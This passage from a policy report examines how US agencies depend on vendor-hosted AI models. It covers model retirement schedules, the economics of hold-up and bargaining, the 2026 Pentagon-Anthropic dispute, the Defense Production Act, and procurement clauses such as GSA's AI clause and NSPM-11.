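| OpenAI, own platform | Six months, three for variants, as little as two weeks for previews | 16 months for GPT-5 | Cloud companies' dates usually apply if they buy through one |
| Microsoft Azure | 60 days | Usually 18 months | Same clock, but about 30 days to test the replacement in the government cloud |
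| AWS | Six months, or 45 days for some newer models | At least 12 months for models launched before September 2026 | Separate dates for the government regions |
| Google, developer service | Two weeks for Gemini 4 Argon | Nine weeks for that model | Separate dates on Google's cloud platform |

### Retirements that customers fought

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users complained, and the company brought the model back for paying subscribers. Nairametrics (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised ample notice before any future retirement. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later.

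By then 0.1% of ChatGPT users chose GPT-4o on a given day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Many of them were attached to its conversational style, which is not a concern for governments. But OpenAI let business customers keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in custom assistants they had built with it, and developers could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface. Earlier complaints had led OpenAI to keep the model available to paying subscribers for about six more months.

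Customers who had built systems on Google's Gemini 2.5 models fared worse. Google first planned to retire Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash in June 2026. In a forum post, *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models for gemini-2.5-flash and gemini-2.5-pro*, a customer asked what to move to, since the newer models were still previews. On 2 April, Google moved the date to 16 October, according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes*. Some time before that date, requests to the models began to fail. Users on another thread, *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, reported that their products had gone offline, and the models came back while they were still posting. On the thread, Google has not explained the failure, and one user guessed that someone had disabled the wrong model.

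On 18 September Google told users of its developer service that it would keep serving the Gemini 2.5 models "until further notice". It gave that notice on 2 November, and from 1 December it redirected requests for 2.5 Pro and Flash to other models. An agency planning around these dates would have had to change its plan several times in a year.

Sending requests to another model keeps a service running, but the office may not realise that it is now using an untested model. Microsoft similarly moved some GPT-4o users in its government cloud to GPT-4.1 on 31 March 2026. Its commercial customers can turn off automatic upgrades, but the service then stops on the retirement date. Automatic upgrades are better for a chat tool, but for benefits decisions an agency might reasonably prefer a stoppage that everyone notices to a silent change in claimants' results.

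### Why a customer cannot keep a retired hosted model

After support for Windows XP ended, an office that had not replaced it could keep using it because the software was installed on the office's own computers. An office that uses a hosted model has only a network address and an access key, and requests to that address return an error once the vendor retires the model.

Some vendors offer a rough equivalent of custom support. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, and AWS allows private arrangements between a customer and the model's developer. Neither policy lists a price, and the vendor can refuse. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them available again one day, but an office with cases waiting can't plan around that possibility.

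A deployed copy is much more like XP, because it keeps working after the vendor retires the model, although the licence may require the agency to stop using it. Its knowledge ends when its training data does, so it becomes outdated, and people keep discovering prompts that get past its restrictions. The software that runs the model also needs ordinary security updates.

An agency that buys a model through a government cloud does not have a deployed copy in this sense. AWS runs Claude models on its own computers in GovCloud, its region for US government work. It retired Claude 3 Haiku there on 10 September 2026, the same day as in most of its commercial regions. Buying through AWS protects an agency from a sudden cut-off by Anthropic, but not from AWS's retirement schedule.

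### Open-weight models as insurance

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. They cannot recall a copy that an agency has already saved, so open-weight models offer strong protection against a vendor's decision to withdraw a model.

But most customers rent these models from a cloud company, which can stop offering them. AWS will withdraw its older Llama, Gemma, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen models on 30 March 2027, after six months' notice. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced in July 2026 that 16 hosted open models would be withdrawn in October. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud host, gives 14 days' notice.

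The agency can then run the model itself if it has the computers. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes when stored at two bytes each. That fits on a cheap disk, but running the model at that precision takes at least two specialised chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The larger Qwen coding model on AWS's list has 480 billion weights and would need more than 12 such chips. The agency also has to get security approval for the machines. If it starts preparing only when the hosting ends, it will have a gap in service even though it has a copy of the model.

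Another weakness of open models is that developers usually improve them by releasing a new model and leaving the old one as it is. Open weights still have an advantage over XP here, because anyone with the weights and the skill can retrain them, while only Microsoft could repair XP. Few agencies have that skill in-house, so most would pay a contractor.

An agency seeking protection against the end of support also needs a model that its own government is unlikely to ban. This narrows its options, since 12 of the 16 models that Google Cloud dropped came from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek.

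### When the vendor fails

The Los Angeles school district, the second largest in the United States, launched a chatbot called Ed in March 2024 to guide students and parents through grades, attendance and school services. AllHere, a small company in Boston, built it under a contract worth up to $6 million over five years. In June AllHere ran short of money and furloughed most of its staff, and the district turned the chatbot off less than three months after its launch. AllHere filed for bankruptcy in August. In November federal prosecutors charged its founder with defrauding investors.

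The district had paid about $3 million. It lost the chatbot and the people who knew how it worked, but kept the website around it. It also had to deal with a former AllHere manager's claim that the company had mishandled student data, and hardly anyone was left there to answer questions. Families lost little, because they had used Ed for only a few weeks and could still find the same information in the older ways.

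Insolvency gives customers less warning than an ordinary retirement, and complaints do not help because the company has no money to keep the service going. The usual remedy is escrow, in which the vendor deposits code or model weights with a third party. The biggest AI developers are unlikely to become insolvent. Small integrators are a greater risk for agencies, because their products can disappear when they fail, even if the developer of the underlying model is financially sound.

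### Model lifetimes and government contracts

US agencies commonly sign service contracts for one year with four optional extra years, and a security approval often lasts three years. A model that is available for only 18 months will be retired before a full five-year contract or a three-year approval ends. The agency has even less time to use the model if part of those 18 months passes before officials approve it.

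Agencies that needed security approval for sensitive civilian or military work could use Claude 3 Haiku in AWS GovCloud for fifteen and a half months. The model's name includes a date in March 2024, and AWS announced on 23 May 2025 that it had passed the required reviews (*Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval*, 2025). AWS retired it from GovCloud in September 2026, 30 months after the date in its name.

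The table below assumes that an agency starts using each model on the day it is approved, keeps it until retirement, and always has a newly approved successor ready, so real agencies will do worse.

| Model | Lifetime (months) | Wait for approval (months) | Usable time (months) | Replacements in a five-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku in GovCloud | 30 | 14.5 | 15.5 | 3 |
| 18-month model, quick approval | 18 | 1.5 | 16.5 | 3 |
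| 18-month model, slower approval | 18 | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| 18-month model, one-year approval | 18 | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| 18-month model, full approval from scratch | 18 | 18 | 0 | Never in use |

The last row uses the Pentagon AI chief's estimate of 18 months for a full approval, which mostly applies to a new vendor or system. A new model on an already approved platform gets approved faster, and the wait is getting shorter. AWS's *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2025) announced the model's arrival in GovCloud almost five months after the date in its name. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took six weeks, as AWS (2025) reported that November. The second and third rows are therefore the most realistic, and they imply a replacement every 12 to 16 months even without a dispute.

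Testing alone takes about 220 reviewer hours for each kind of task, so an agency with ten kinds would need 2,200 hours for every replacement, which is more than one person's working year. Agencies that save their old model's graded answers can roughly halve that, and others will probably test less.

Because models are retired regularly, some of the disruption that follows a ban would have happened without it. The State Department dropped Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its chatbot in March 2026 on the president's order. Anthropic retired that model from its own platforms on 30 November, and AWS will end it in its commercial regions in April 2027, so the department would probably have had to replace it within about a year anyway. The department switched to GPT-4.1, which is due to retire in January 2027 at OpenAI and, on the May schedule, in October 2027 in Microsoft's government cloud. The ban brought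 one replacement forward by several months and took away the time to prepare for it.

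## How dependence gives each side bargaining power

An agency that would need months to replace a model has a weak bargaining position long before anyone withdraws it, because the vendor knows how long replacement would take. The vendor may also depend on the government for revenue, security approvals and business from contractors that want military work. Which side gives way in a dispute depends largely on what each would have left if the relationship ended.

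### Hold-up and the outside option

Economists call it hold-up when one party makes an investment that is worth much more inside a particular relationship than outside it, and the other party then demands better terms. In a 1978 article, Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian gave the example of a printing press. A publisher hires the press for $5,500 a day, and the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. Once the owner has installed the press, the publisher can push the rate down almost to $3,500, and the owner will still do better to accept than to leave. An owner who foresees this may never buy the press, so the fear of hold-up can do damage even if nobody attempts it.

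Hold-up is harder to prove in real cases. The article's best-known example was Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors. The economists argued that Fisher Body exploited the carmaker's dependence until General Motors bought the company in 1926. Ronald Coase re-examined the history in 2000 and concluded that no hold-up had taken place.

An agency makes this kind of investment when it writes prompts for one model, trains staff to use it and switches off the systems it replaced. Vendors do too. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting for its security clearance and built special models for national security users, and neither the clearance nor the models are worth much to other customers.

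A party's outside option is what it would have if it walked away. The publisher's threat works because the owner's outside option is $3,500. An agency's outside option is to use another model or do the work by hand.

### A worked bargain

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a formula for how two parties would divide the gains from a deal. Each side's gain is the difference between what it would get from the deal and what it would get without one, and the predicted agreement maximizes the product of the two gains.

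Suppose a relationship between a government and an AI vendor is worth 100 a month in total. Without a deal, the vendor could earn 20 by selling its capacity elsewhere, and the government, which has no substitute, would get nothing. If the government's share is x, the vendor's is 100 − x, and the product of their gains is:

x × (100 − x − 20)

This is largest when x is 40, so the government gets 40 and the vendor gets 60. When money can be split freely, the rule simplifies to:

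government's share = its alternative + ½ × (100 − its alternative − vendor's alternative)

If the government has a substitute worth 60, its share rises by 30 a month to 60 + ½ × (100 − 60 − 20) = 70, even though it never uses the substitute. The vendor gets the remaining 30.

The same example also illustrates hold-up. Before the agency builds its work around one model, a rival's model is worth 60 to it, and it can negotiate a share of 70. Afterward, the rival's model is worth nothing to the agency until engineers rebuild everything, and the agency's share falls to 40 if the vendor reopens the terms.

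| Situation | Government's alternative | Vendor's alternative | Government gets | Vendor gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Substitute worth 60, ready now | 60 | 20 | 70 | 30 |
| The same substitute, ready after 6 months of a 24-month contract | 45 on average | 20 | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| No substitute, but the government can make refusal cost the vendor 40 | 0 | −20 | 60 | 40 |
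| Substitute worth 85 | 85 | 20 | 85, without a deal | 20, without a deal |

Even a slow substitute is worth a lot in a long contract. The last row has no deal because the two sides' alternatives add up to 105, so both do better without one.

These figures depend on Nash's assumptions. In some later theories, an alternative matters only if it beats what the party would get from the deal anyway. There, two equally patient parties split the 100 evenly, the vendor's 20 makes no difference, and a substitute worth 60 raises the government's share only from 50 to 60. Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton tested both rules in a 1989 laboratory experiment, and the later rule predicted people's behaviour better, though a good substitute helps the government under either.

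The model also leaves out much of what matters in a dispute with a government:

- **Reputation.** A vendor that drops a restriction for one customer can expect others to ask for the same, and a government that accepts a restriction from one supplier can expect more of them.
- **Law.** Courts can stop either side from carrying out a threat, as the California court did for part of the ban on Claude.
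- **Public opinion.** Refusing can pay. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store on 28 February, the day after the ban, and some users reportedly uninstalled ChatGPT over OpenAI's Pentagon deal, according to the Congressional Research Service.
- **Punishment outside the contract.** The fourth row of the table puts a number on this, but a real vendor has to guess how far the government will go.

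The model also predicts an agreement whenever one would benefit both sides, but the two sides reached none in 2026. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how negotiators can gain by making themselves unable to concede, and how talks can collapse if both sides do this. Hegseth's January order gave the Pentagon 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into all its AI contracts, which left its negotiators little room for exceptions. Anthropic told the Pentagon that dropping its limits would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded. After both positions became public, either side would have looked beaten if it had conceded. The negotiators still thought a deal was close as late as 4 March.

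### Chokepoints

Political scientists have studied similar pressure between states. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and that a state with legal power over a hub can monitor what passes through it and cut others off. One of their examples was SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. The United States obtained SWIFT's data after the September 11 attacks, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European sanctions that Washington had pressed for.

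Advanced AI has a similar structure, because a handful of mostly American companies make the leading models. The US government used this chokepoint when it ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to keep foreigners off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, an order it lifted on 30 June. The Congressional Research Service notes that the cut-off reportedly renewed other countries' efforts to rely less on American technology. Using a chokepoint therefore gives other countries a reason to find alternatives, which weakens the threat next time.

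Both sides had leverage in the Claude dispute. Anthropic made the only language model running on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the Pentagon controlled access to the defence market, which many of Anthropic's business customers needed.

### What each side held in February 2026

The Pentagon looked badly exposed, with war against Iran about to begin. Tiron (2026) reported in *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* that defence staff also liked Claude because it was easy to use.

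Anthropic had less bargaining power than the Pentagon's dependence suggests, because the Pentagon had a deployed copy of Anthropic's model that Anthropic could not switch off. The company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were largely contractual, so the Pentagon needed its permission more than its help. Anthropic could withhold newer versions, but that threat would have become serious only as the deployed copy became outdated. Anthropic also gave up leverage by offering to help the Pentagon move off its model.

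At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from". This was largely true of unclassified work. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) described Anthropic as the last of its peers not supplying the military's new internal network. For classified work, only Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly agreed to the terms, and its model was not yet in use. The Pentagon had a substitute, but it was months away, as in the third row of the table.

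The government had little bargaining power as a customer. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. In February the company put its run-rate revenue, an annual figure projected from current sales, at $14 billion, so the Pentagon's business was at most about 0.7% of the total. By late May, when the run rate had passed $47 billion, that share had fallen to at most about 0.2%.

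The pressure on other companies was far stronger. Anthropic told the court that the full ban could cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the ban, and several law firms advised contractors to review their ties to the company. Anthropic made its forecasts for a lawsuit. Its revenue more than tripled in the following months, although the injunction was in force for most of that time.

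Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity between military suppliers and Anthropic had this effect even though no law allowed it, as the government's lawyers eventually conceded. At an earlier hearing in March, they had refused to agree to an injunction against the ban. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce it quietly by giving future contracts to other companies. A contractor has no practical way to prove that it lost a bid for this reason, so it is safer to obey.

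The contractor pressure also continued after Anthropic won in court in August. After the ruling, Emil Michael announced that the company was still a supply chain risk for the Pentagon and its industrial base, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. The second designation was still in force.

### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

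Hegseth also threatened to compel supply under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for national defence. Three of its seven original parts survive. Title I covers priority orders and the allocation of goods, Title III lets the government pay companies to expand production, and Title VII includes powers to collect information. The power to requisition property lapsed in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, so the act no longer lets the government seize a model.

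President Biden had used Title VII of the Defense Production Act to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests. Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published the day after the meeting. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but he thought both sides had serious legal arguments.

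Title I lets the government put its own orders at the front of the queue, require a company to accept a contract, and allocate goods and services on whatever conditions the president considers necessary. The government routinely prioritizes its own orders, but it has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have said little about how far that power goes.

The legal answer would have depended on what the Pentagon demanded. If it wanted the same Claude without the contractual limits, it could have argued that the product was the same and only the terms of sale differed. Anthropic could have replied that it had never sold Claude to anyone without limits, so the order was for a product it did not supply. The regulations let a company reject an order for a product it does not supply unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the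 allocation power arguably favoured the government.

An order to retrain Claude without its built-in refusals would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. Rozenshtein compared such an order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. Those attempts relied on a different and weaker law, and a federal magistrate judge in New York rejected one of them. A retraining order would also raise the unsettled question of whether the First Amendment protects a company's choices about how its model behaves.

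The threat could work without a court ever ruling on these questions. Refusing an order under the act is a crime, so Rozenshtein expected that a company would obey under protest and ask a judge to block the order. A company facing that prospect may prefer to settle. But using the threat could weaken support for the act in Congress, which has to renew it periodically. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reported a warning from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim that turning the act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it.

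Many critics saw a contradiction in threatening both an order under the act and a supply chain designation, since the act is for products that national defence needs and the designation is for suppliers too dangerous to use. The two threats are consistent if the Pentagon's only aim was to end Anthropic's say over how the Pentagon used Claude, because an order would remove the company's limits and a designation would remove the company as a supplier. They are much harder to reconcile with the government's later argument in court that Anthropic might secretly corrupt future models, because a government that believed this would not force the company to keep supplying them.

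The administration chose the designation, but part of the contradiction remained. During the phase-out, the Pentagon required Anthropic to supply a product that contractors had to stop using in Pentagon work.

The government may not be able to repeat the threat in the same form. Most powers under the Defense Production Act were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. On 8 October the president announced up to $150 million of Title III money for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). The announcement shows that the government was still providing money under the act, but not that the president could still use Title I to compel a company.

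### Mythos during the ban

On 7 April, less than six weeks after the ban, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave about 50 partners access so they could strengthen their defences, and briefed senior officials at several agencies. On 17 April, Amodei met White House officials to discuss working together. According to news reports around then, the Office of Management and Budget was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) were starting to deploy it. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, belongs to the Defense Department, so one part of the department was adopting an Anthropic model while the rest was removing Claude.

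By early May the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation and take on new Anthropic models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* reports that Trump then issued a national security memorandum on AI ordering agencies to end contracts with any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI. The memo allows limited waivers for pressing needs, and the NSA's use of Mythos is reportedly such a case.

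The bargaining model would predict this waiver. The Pentagon enforced the rule where it could buy a good enough chatbot from several companies, and the government made an exception where one company had something the others lacked. But this kind of advantage may not last long. Axios wrote in early May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already matched Mythos's capabilities, about a month after Anthropic announced the model.

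Officials also had a reasonable case for treating Mythos differently. An analyst can check whether a software flaw that Mythos reports is real, and can run the model on isolated machines. A commander has much less opportunity to check an intelligence summary during an operation. This argument supports removing Claude from some systems sooner than others, but it is inconsistent with a finding that nothing milder than full exclusion was available.

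Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, thought the memorandum might give the administration another chance to cancel Anthropic's contracts if it lost in court. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, doubted this. She thought the memorandum mainly addressed the government's dependence on single suppliers and would change little until officials wrote it into individual contracts. If they do, future vendors will know the government's position before they start work, which is fairer than learning it after the military has come to rely on them.

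### The argument over vendor limits

The government's supporters argue that a private company should not be able to veto lawful government action. Thayer said that a vendor cannot expect the benefits of being embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations", and he wanted decisions about war to rest with those most accountable to the public. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither can replace Anthropic's chief executive. Lawfare thought the designation legally weak but accepted that, from the government's point of view, Claude raised real concerns about vendor reliability.

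Anthropic's defenders reply that refusing to sell something is different from a veto, since the government can buy it elsewhere. Refusal comes close to a veto only when there is no other supplier, and the Pentagon was partly responsible for the lack of one. The defenders also point out that the executive branch is usually the first to judge whether its own conduct is lawful, and that law can lag behind technology.

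Existing law does not resolve Anthropic's concern about autonomous weapons. No law bans the Pentagon from using them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The main rule is a Pentagon directive that sets out how such weapons get approved. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each strike. The Pentagon can revise the directive, and Trump's memorandum told Hegseth to submit a new version within 90 days. "All lawful uses" therefore covers some weapons that Anthropic thought its model could not safely control, and the Pentagon can widen that category.

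This is a good argument for Congress to set the rules, as Rozenshtein recommended, but it does not show that a company should set them. Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive and to describe the autonomous weapons it approves each year, but it has not passed a law on how the military may use AI models.

The case for letting a vendor refuse rests on both technical and moral grounds. Anthropic based its limit on autonomous weapons mainly on a judgment about reliability. Amodei told Michael in January that the company's proposals came from knowing its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A developer usually knows more than a customer about how its product fails, although the Pentagon can run its own tests. A reliability limit should end once models become good enough. The limit on mass surveillance was also partly technical, but Anthropic mainly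 objected that such surveillance violates fundamental rights, and better models would not remove that objection. A company may hold that position, but its engineering knowledge gives it no special authority on moral questions.

Even people who accept the government's right to change suppliers may object to punishing one. Reason's *Pentagon to Anthropic* (2026) called ending the contract disappointing but within bounds, and treated compulsion and the risk label as abuses. The trade associations in TechNet's brief warned that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government work was worth the risk if a contract dispute could lead to a security finding. The Cato Institute's Jennifer Huddleston argued that blacklisting one company also shows others what the government will do to get its way.

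There is little evidence so far that companies will stop selling to the military. Eight had agreed to supply its classified networks by May. They are more likely to stop asking for limits, since Hegseth's January order leaves little room for any. But several of Anthropic's rivals had accepted the Pentagon's terms before the ban, so fear of punishment cannot explain their decisions.

The deterrent will probably be strongest for smaller companies. Anthropic could refuse because the Pentagon provided less than 1% of its revenue. An integrator that earns most of its money from military work would risk its survival by refusing, however good its reasons.

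### Switching off a faulty system

Dependence also affects what an agency does when its own system makes errors. Suppose the hypothetical benefits office finds that its model wrongly refuses some claims. Switching the model off would cause a 90-day service gap that leaves 13,500 claims undecided, while keeping it would let the office decide all 36,000 claims that arrive in that time, some of them wrongly.

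If managers consider one wrong refusal as bad as ten claims left waiting, they should switch the model off when it would wrongly refuse more than 1,350 people, or 3.75% of claims. If the office has cut so many staff that 27,000 claims would be left waiting, the threshold doubles to 7.5%. The ten-to-one ratio is arbitrary, but at any ratio the office with fewer staff will tolerate twice the error rate. An office with a tested second model would have no backlog and could switch off a faulty model at a much lower error rate.

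Managers rarely know the error rate, and dependence may make them less keen to find out. An office that could not manage without its model has little to gain from a test showing that the model is unsafe, because the result would force it to choose between a large backlog and knowingly using a faulty tool.

The Pentagon's continued use of Claude after the ban is hard to interpret. Officials may not have believed the model was dangerous, or they may have believed it but had no replacement. The Pentagon's exemption rules also favoured the units least able to stop using it, regardless of how large the risk was.

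Pressure on vendors can also reduce what an agency learns about faults. Customers need warnings like Amodei's that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but Michael's risk memo counted the company's public statements and its question about a military operation against it. Other vendors may conclude that it is safer to say less about their models' weaknesses and ask fewer questions about how agencies use them. A vendor that gets most of its income from the government has a further reason to keep quiet, because it could lose its contract by admitting a serious fault.

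## Contract terms and escrow

An agency has the best chance of getting protective contract terms before it signs, while it can still choose another vendor's model. The important terms cover how long the vendor must keep providing the service, how much notice it must give, what happens to the agency's data and prompts, and whether the vendor may change a system that staff already use. Nearly all of these terms restrain the vendor, so they protect an agency much less when its own government orders it to stop using the system.

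### Keeping the vendor at work

Most US government contracts contain a disputes clause that requires the contractor to "proceed diligently with performance of this contract, pending final resolution" of any claim. The lawyer Roland Trope notes in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that commercial contracts seldom impose this duty. A contractor that stopped work would also damage its official performance record, which agencies consult when awarding later contracts.

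Trope gives the example of Google, where more than 3,000 employees signed a letter demanding that the company leave Project Maven, the program that grew into today's Maven system. Google's managers kept the contract but did not seek the next one. A disputes clause can keep a vendor from stopping work suddenly, but it can't make the vendor renew its contract.

The clause binds only the company that signed the contract. In Maven's case that was Palantir, and Anthropic's duties depended on its own agreement with Palantir. Some AI deals fall outside the ordinary procurement rules. Anthropic's direct agreement with the Pentagon was an "other transaction", a flexible arrangement meant to attract companies that don't usually work for the military. The standard clauses do not automatically apply to it. Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the agreement in *A Tale of Three Contracts* without access to its wording,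 so it is unclear what it required of each side if they fell out.

When a contract expires, the agency needs the departing vendor to keep providing the service and help move the work elsewhere, a duty called transition assistance. The standard US continuity of services clause describes the work as "vital to the Government" and requires it to continue "without interruption". If the government gives written notice, the contractor must provide services for up to 90 days after the contract expires and use its "best efforts" to ensure an orderly handover. The government pays the contractor's reasonable costs. Contracting officers decide whether to include this clause. Many service contracts also let the government extend the work for up to six months.

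The hypothetical benefits office needs 120 days to replace its model. If the vendor left without a transition, the backlog would reach 18,000 claims. Ninety days of extra service would leave a 30-day gap and a backlog of 4,500. But the clause suits services such as guarding buildings or staffing a help desk, where the old contractor can train the new one's people. An AI developer can't pass on its model's abilities that way. An agency should therefore specify the help it wants, such as continued access to the old model and exports of prompts and logs.

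### Notice and time to test

In late September 2026 GSA, which buys technology for much of the civilian government, issued a contract clause for language models. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause took effect on 19 October and that contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. GSA adopted it as a temporary departure from its regulations, so formal rulemaking still has to follow. The clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature, including office software. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that it overrides conflicting terms of service.

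Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, identifies the parts that matter most when a model changes. The table also includes one deadline that Wiley reports.

| Event | Contractor's duty |
|---|---|
| Contractor replaces or retires a major version | Reasonable efforts to offer the successor alongside the old model for at least 30 days |
| Contractor replaces or retires a minor version | The same, for at least 15 days |
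| Another company retires the underlying model | Tell the agency within five business days of hearing, and make best efforts to offer the successor once it is available |
| A change makes the model less accurate or weakens its safeguards | Tell the agency within seven days of identifying the change |
| Contractor materially violates the clause | Tell the agency within 72 hours |

An agency that can run both models on the same cases needs about 120 reviewer hours per kind of task to detect a two-point fall in accuracy. One full-time reviewer can do this within 30 days but not within 15. An agency with several kinds of task would need more reviewers or would have to accept a less precise test.

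Zava warns that "reasonable efforts" is not a guarantee of access. The duty is weakest when another company controls the model, as is usually the case when an agency buys through an integrator. The integrator only has to pass on the developer's notice, so the agency gets the time the developer allowed, minus up to five business days. An agency can ask the integrator to share the developer's notice and to negotiate a longer notice period with the developer.

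The clause also does little to limit updates, because a contractor reports a harmful change after identifying it, and staff may have relied on the altered model for weeks by then. An agency that needs stable results should also require a fixed version and the right to approve any change. If the agency runs its own copy, it can enforce this by not installing updates. If the vendor hosts the model, the agency depends on the vendor's promise, but the GSA clause lets the government run its own automated tests on the system its staff use, which could reveal unreported changes.

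GSA's final clause lets the government suspend use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft let it suspend a model until the contractor had fixed performance problems. This helps an agency whose tool is leaking data or making serious errors, but the published accounts of the clause include no requirement that officials have a fallback first.

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contained terms aimed at vendors' discretionary policies, the limits a company sets for its own reasons. The June revision removed those terms and narrowed the government's licence (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). A civilian agency buying under the final clause may therefore still have to accept a vendor's limits on use unless it negotiates them away.

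### Data, prompts and the right to leave

The Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI tells agencies to protect themselves against "vendor lock-in". It suggests protections such as transferring knowledge to the agency and making data and models portable. The memorandum does not cover AI bought for national security systems, so it did not apply to Claude's most important military uses. European agencies can rely on the Data Act's right to switch cloud providers.

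For portability, an agency that stops using a model needs its documents, prompts, fine-tuning examples, saved answers and test cases, as well as a record of what its AI agents did. Under GSA's clause, a contractor must provide a summary of the steps an agent took and the sources it consulted, where the system records them. An agency that collects these summaries while the agent is still running will find it easier to rebuild the process elsewhere.

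Another GSA requirement could make leaving harder. When the contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete government data and custom work, including "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. Deletion protects sensitive material once the company no longer works for the government. But if the agency has not exported its examples and documents, the contractor may destroy the only copy. The agency can avoid this by telling the contractor in writing to delay deletion until the replacement has passed its tests.

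Neglecting these rights has caused problems for the Pentagon before. Trope cites a 2006 Government Accountability Office report on weapons including the C-17 and F-22 aircraft, for which the Army and Air Force had not obtained the technical data rights they needed. This limited their ability to change how they maintained the equipment. In August 2025 the Pentagon published a guide on acquiring intellectual property rights in AI systems. According to Trope, the Pentagon wants the right to modify and upgrade such systems with or without the original contractor. That right is realistic for software written to order but much harder to get for a leading commercial model, whose developer sells access to many customers and treats the weights as its most valuable secret.

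### NSPM-11 and the ban on disabling a system

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a memorandum on AI that Trump signed on 5 June, restricts vendors more than GSA's clause does. It covers the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other bodies that run national security systems. It replaces a memorandum from the Biden administration and attributes "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" to earlier governments.

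The military and intelligence agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their buying processes so they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. They also had to set up exchanges for sharing data and models across separate secure networks. If these work, an office that loses one model might shorten its service gap by switching to another that a different agency has already tested.

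Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. They must also ensure that no one can materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

When companies have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" that conflicts with the memorandum's policies, the responsible officials must terminate the companies' contracts, including their work as subcontractors, as far as the law permits. An agency head may grant a waiver of up to a year where national security requires the relationship, for example for testing, sharing threat intelligence or mission-critical work. The agency head must personally report each waiver in writing to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days.

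Breaking Defense read the termination rule as covering vendors that restrict use. The rule's text doesn't name any company or mention usage policies, but its ban on blocking use could cover them. Unlike a contract term, a refusal trained into the model physically stops the user. The D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "manipulate" in September suggests that courts might treat such refusals as a vendor preventing use. That reading would give officials a lot of discretion over which companies to drop.

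The rule on disabling systems is even more demanding if officials read it literally. Agencies must ensure that a company cannot switch a system off, but a contract clause can only forbid the company from doing so. The vendor or cloud company that runs a hosted model can always stop it. Under that reading, the military could depend only on copies that run on government-controlled computers. Officials will probably settle for a binding promise in many cases, because a literal reading would rule out much of the commercial cloud. Even a promise would change ordinary practice, since a vendor would presumably need the government's approval to retire a model that troops depend on.

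### Putting the memorandum into contracts

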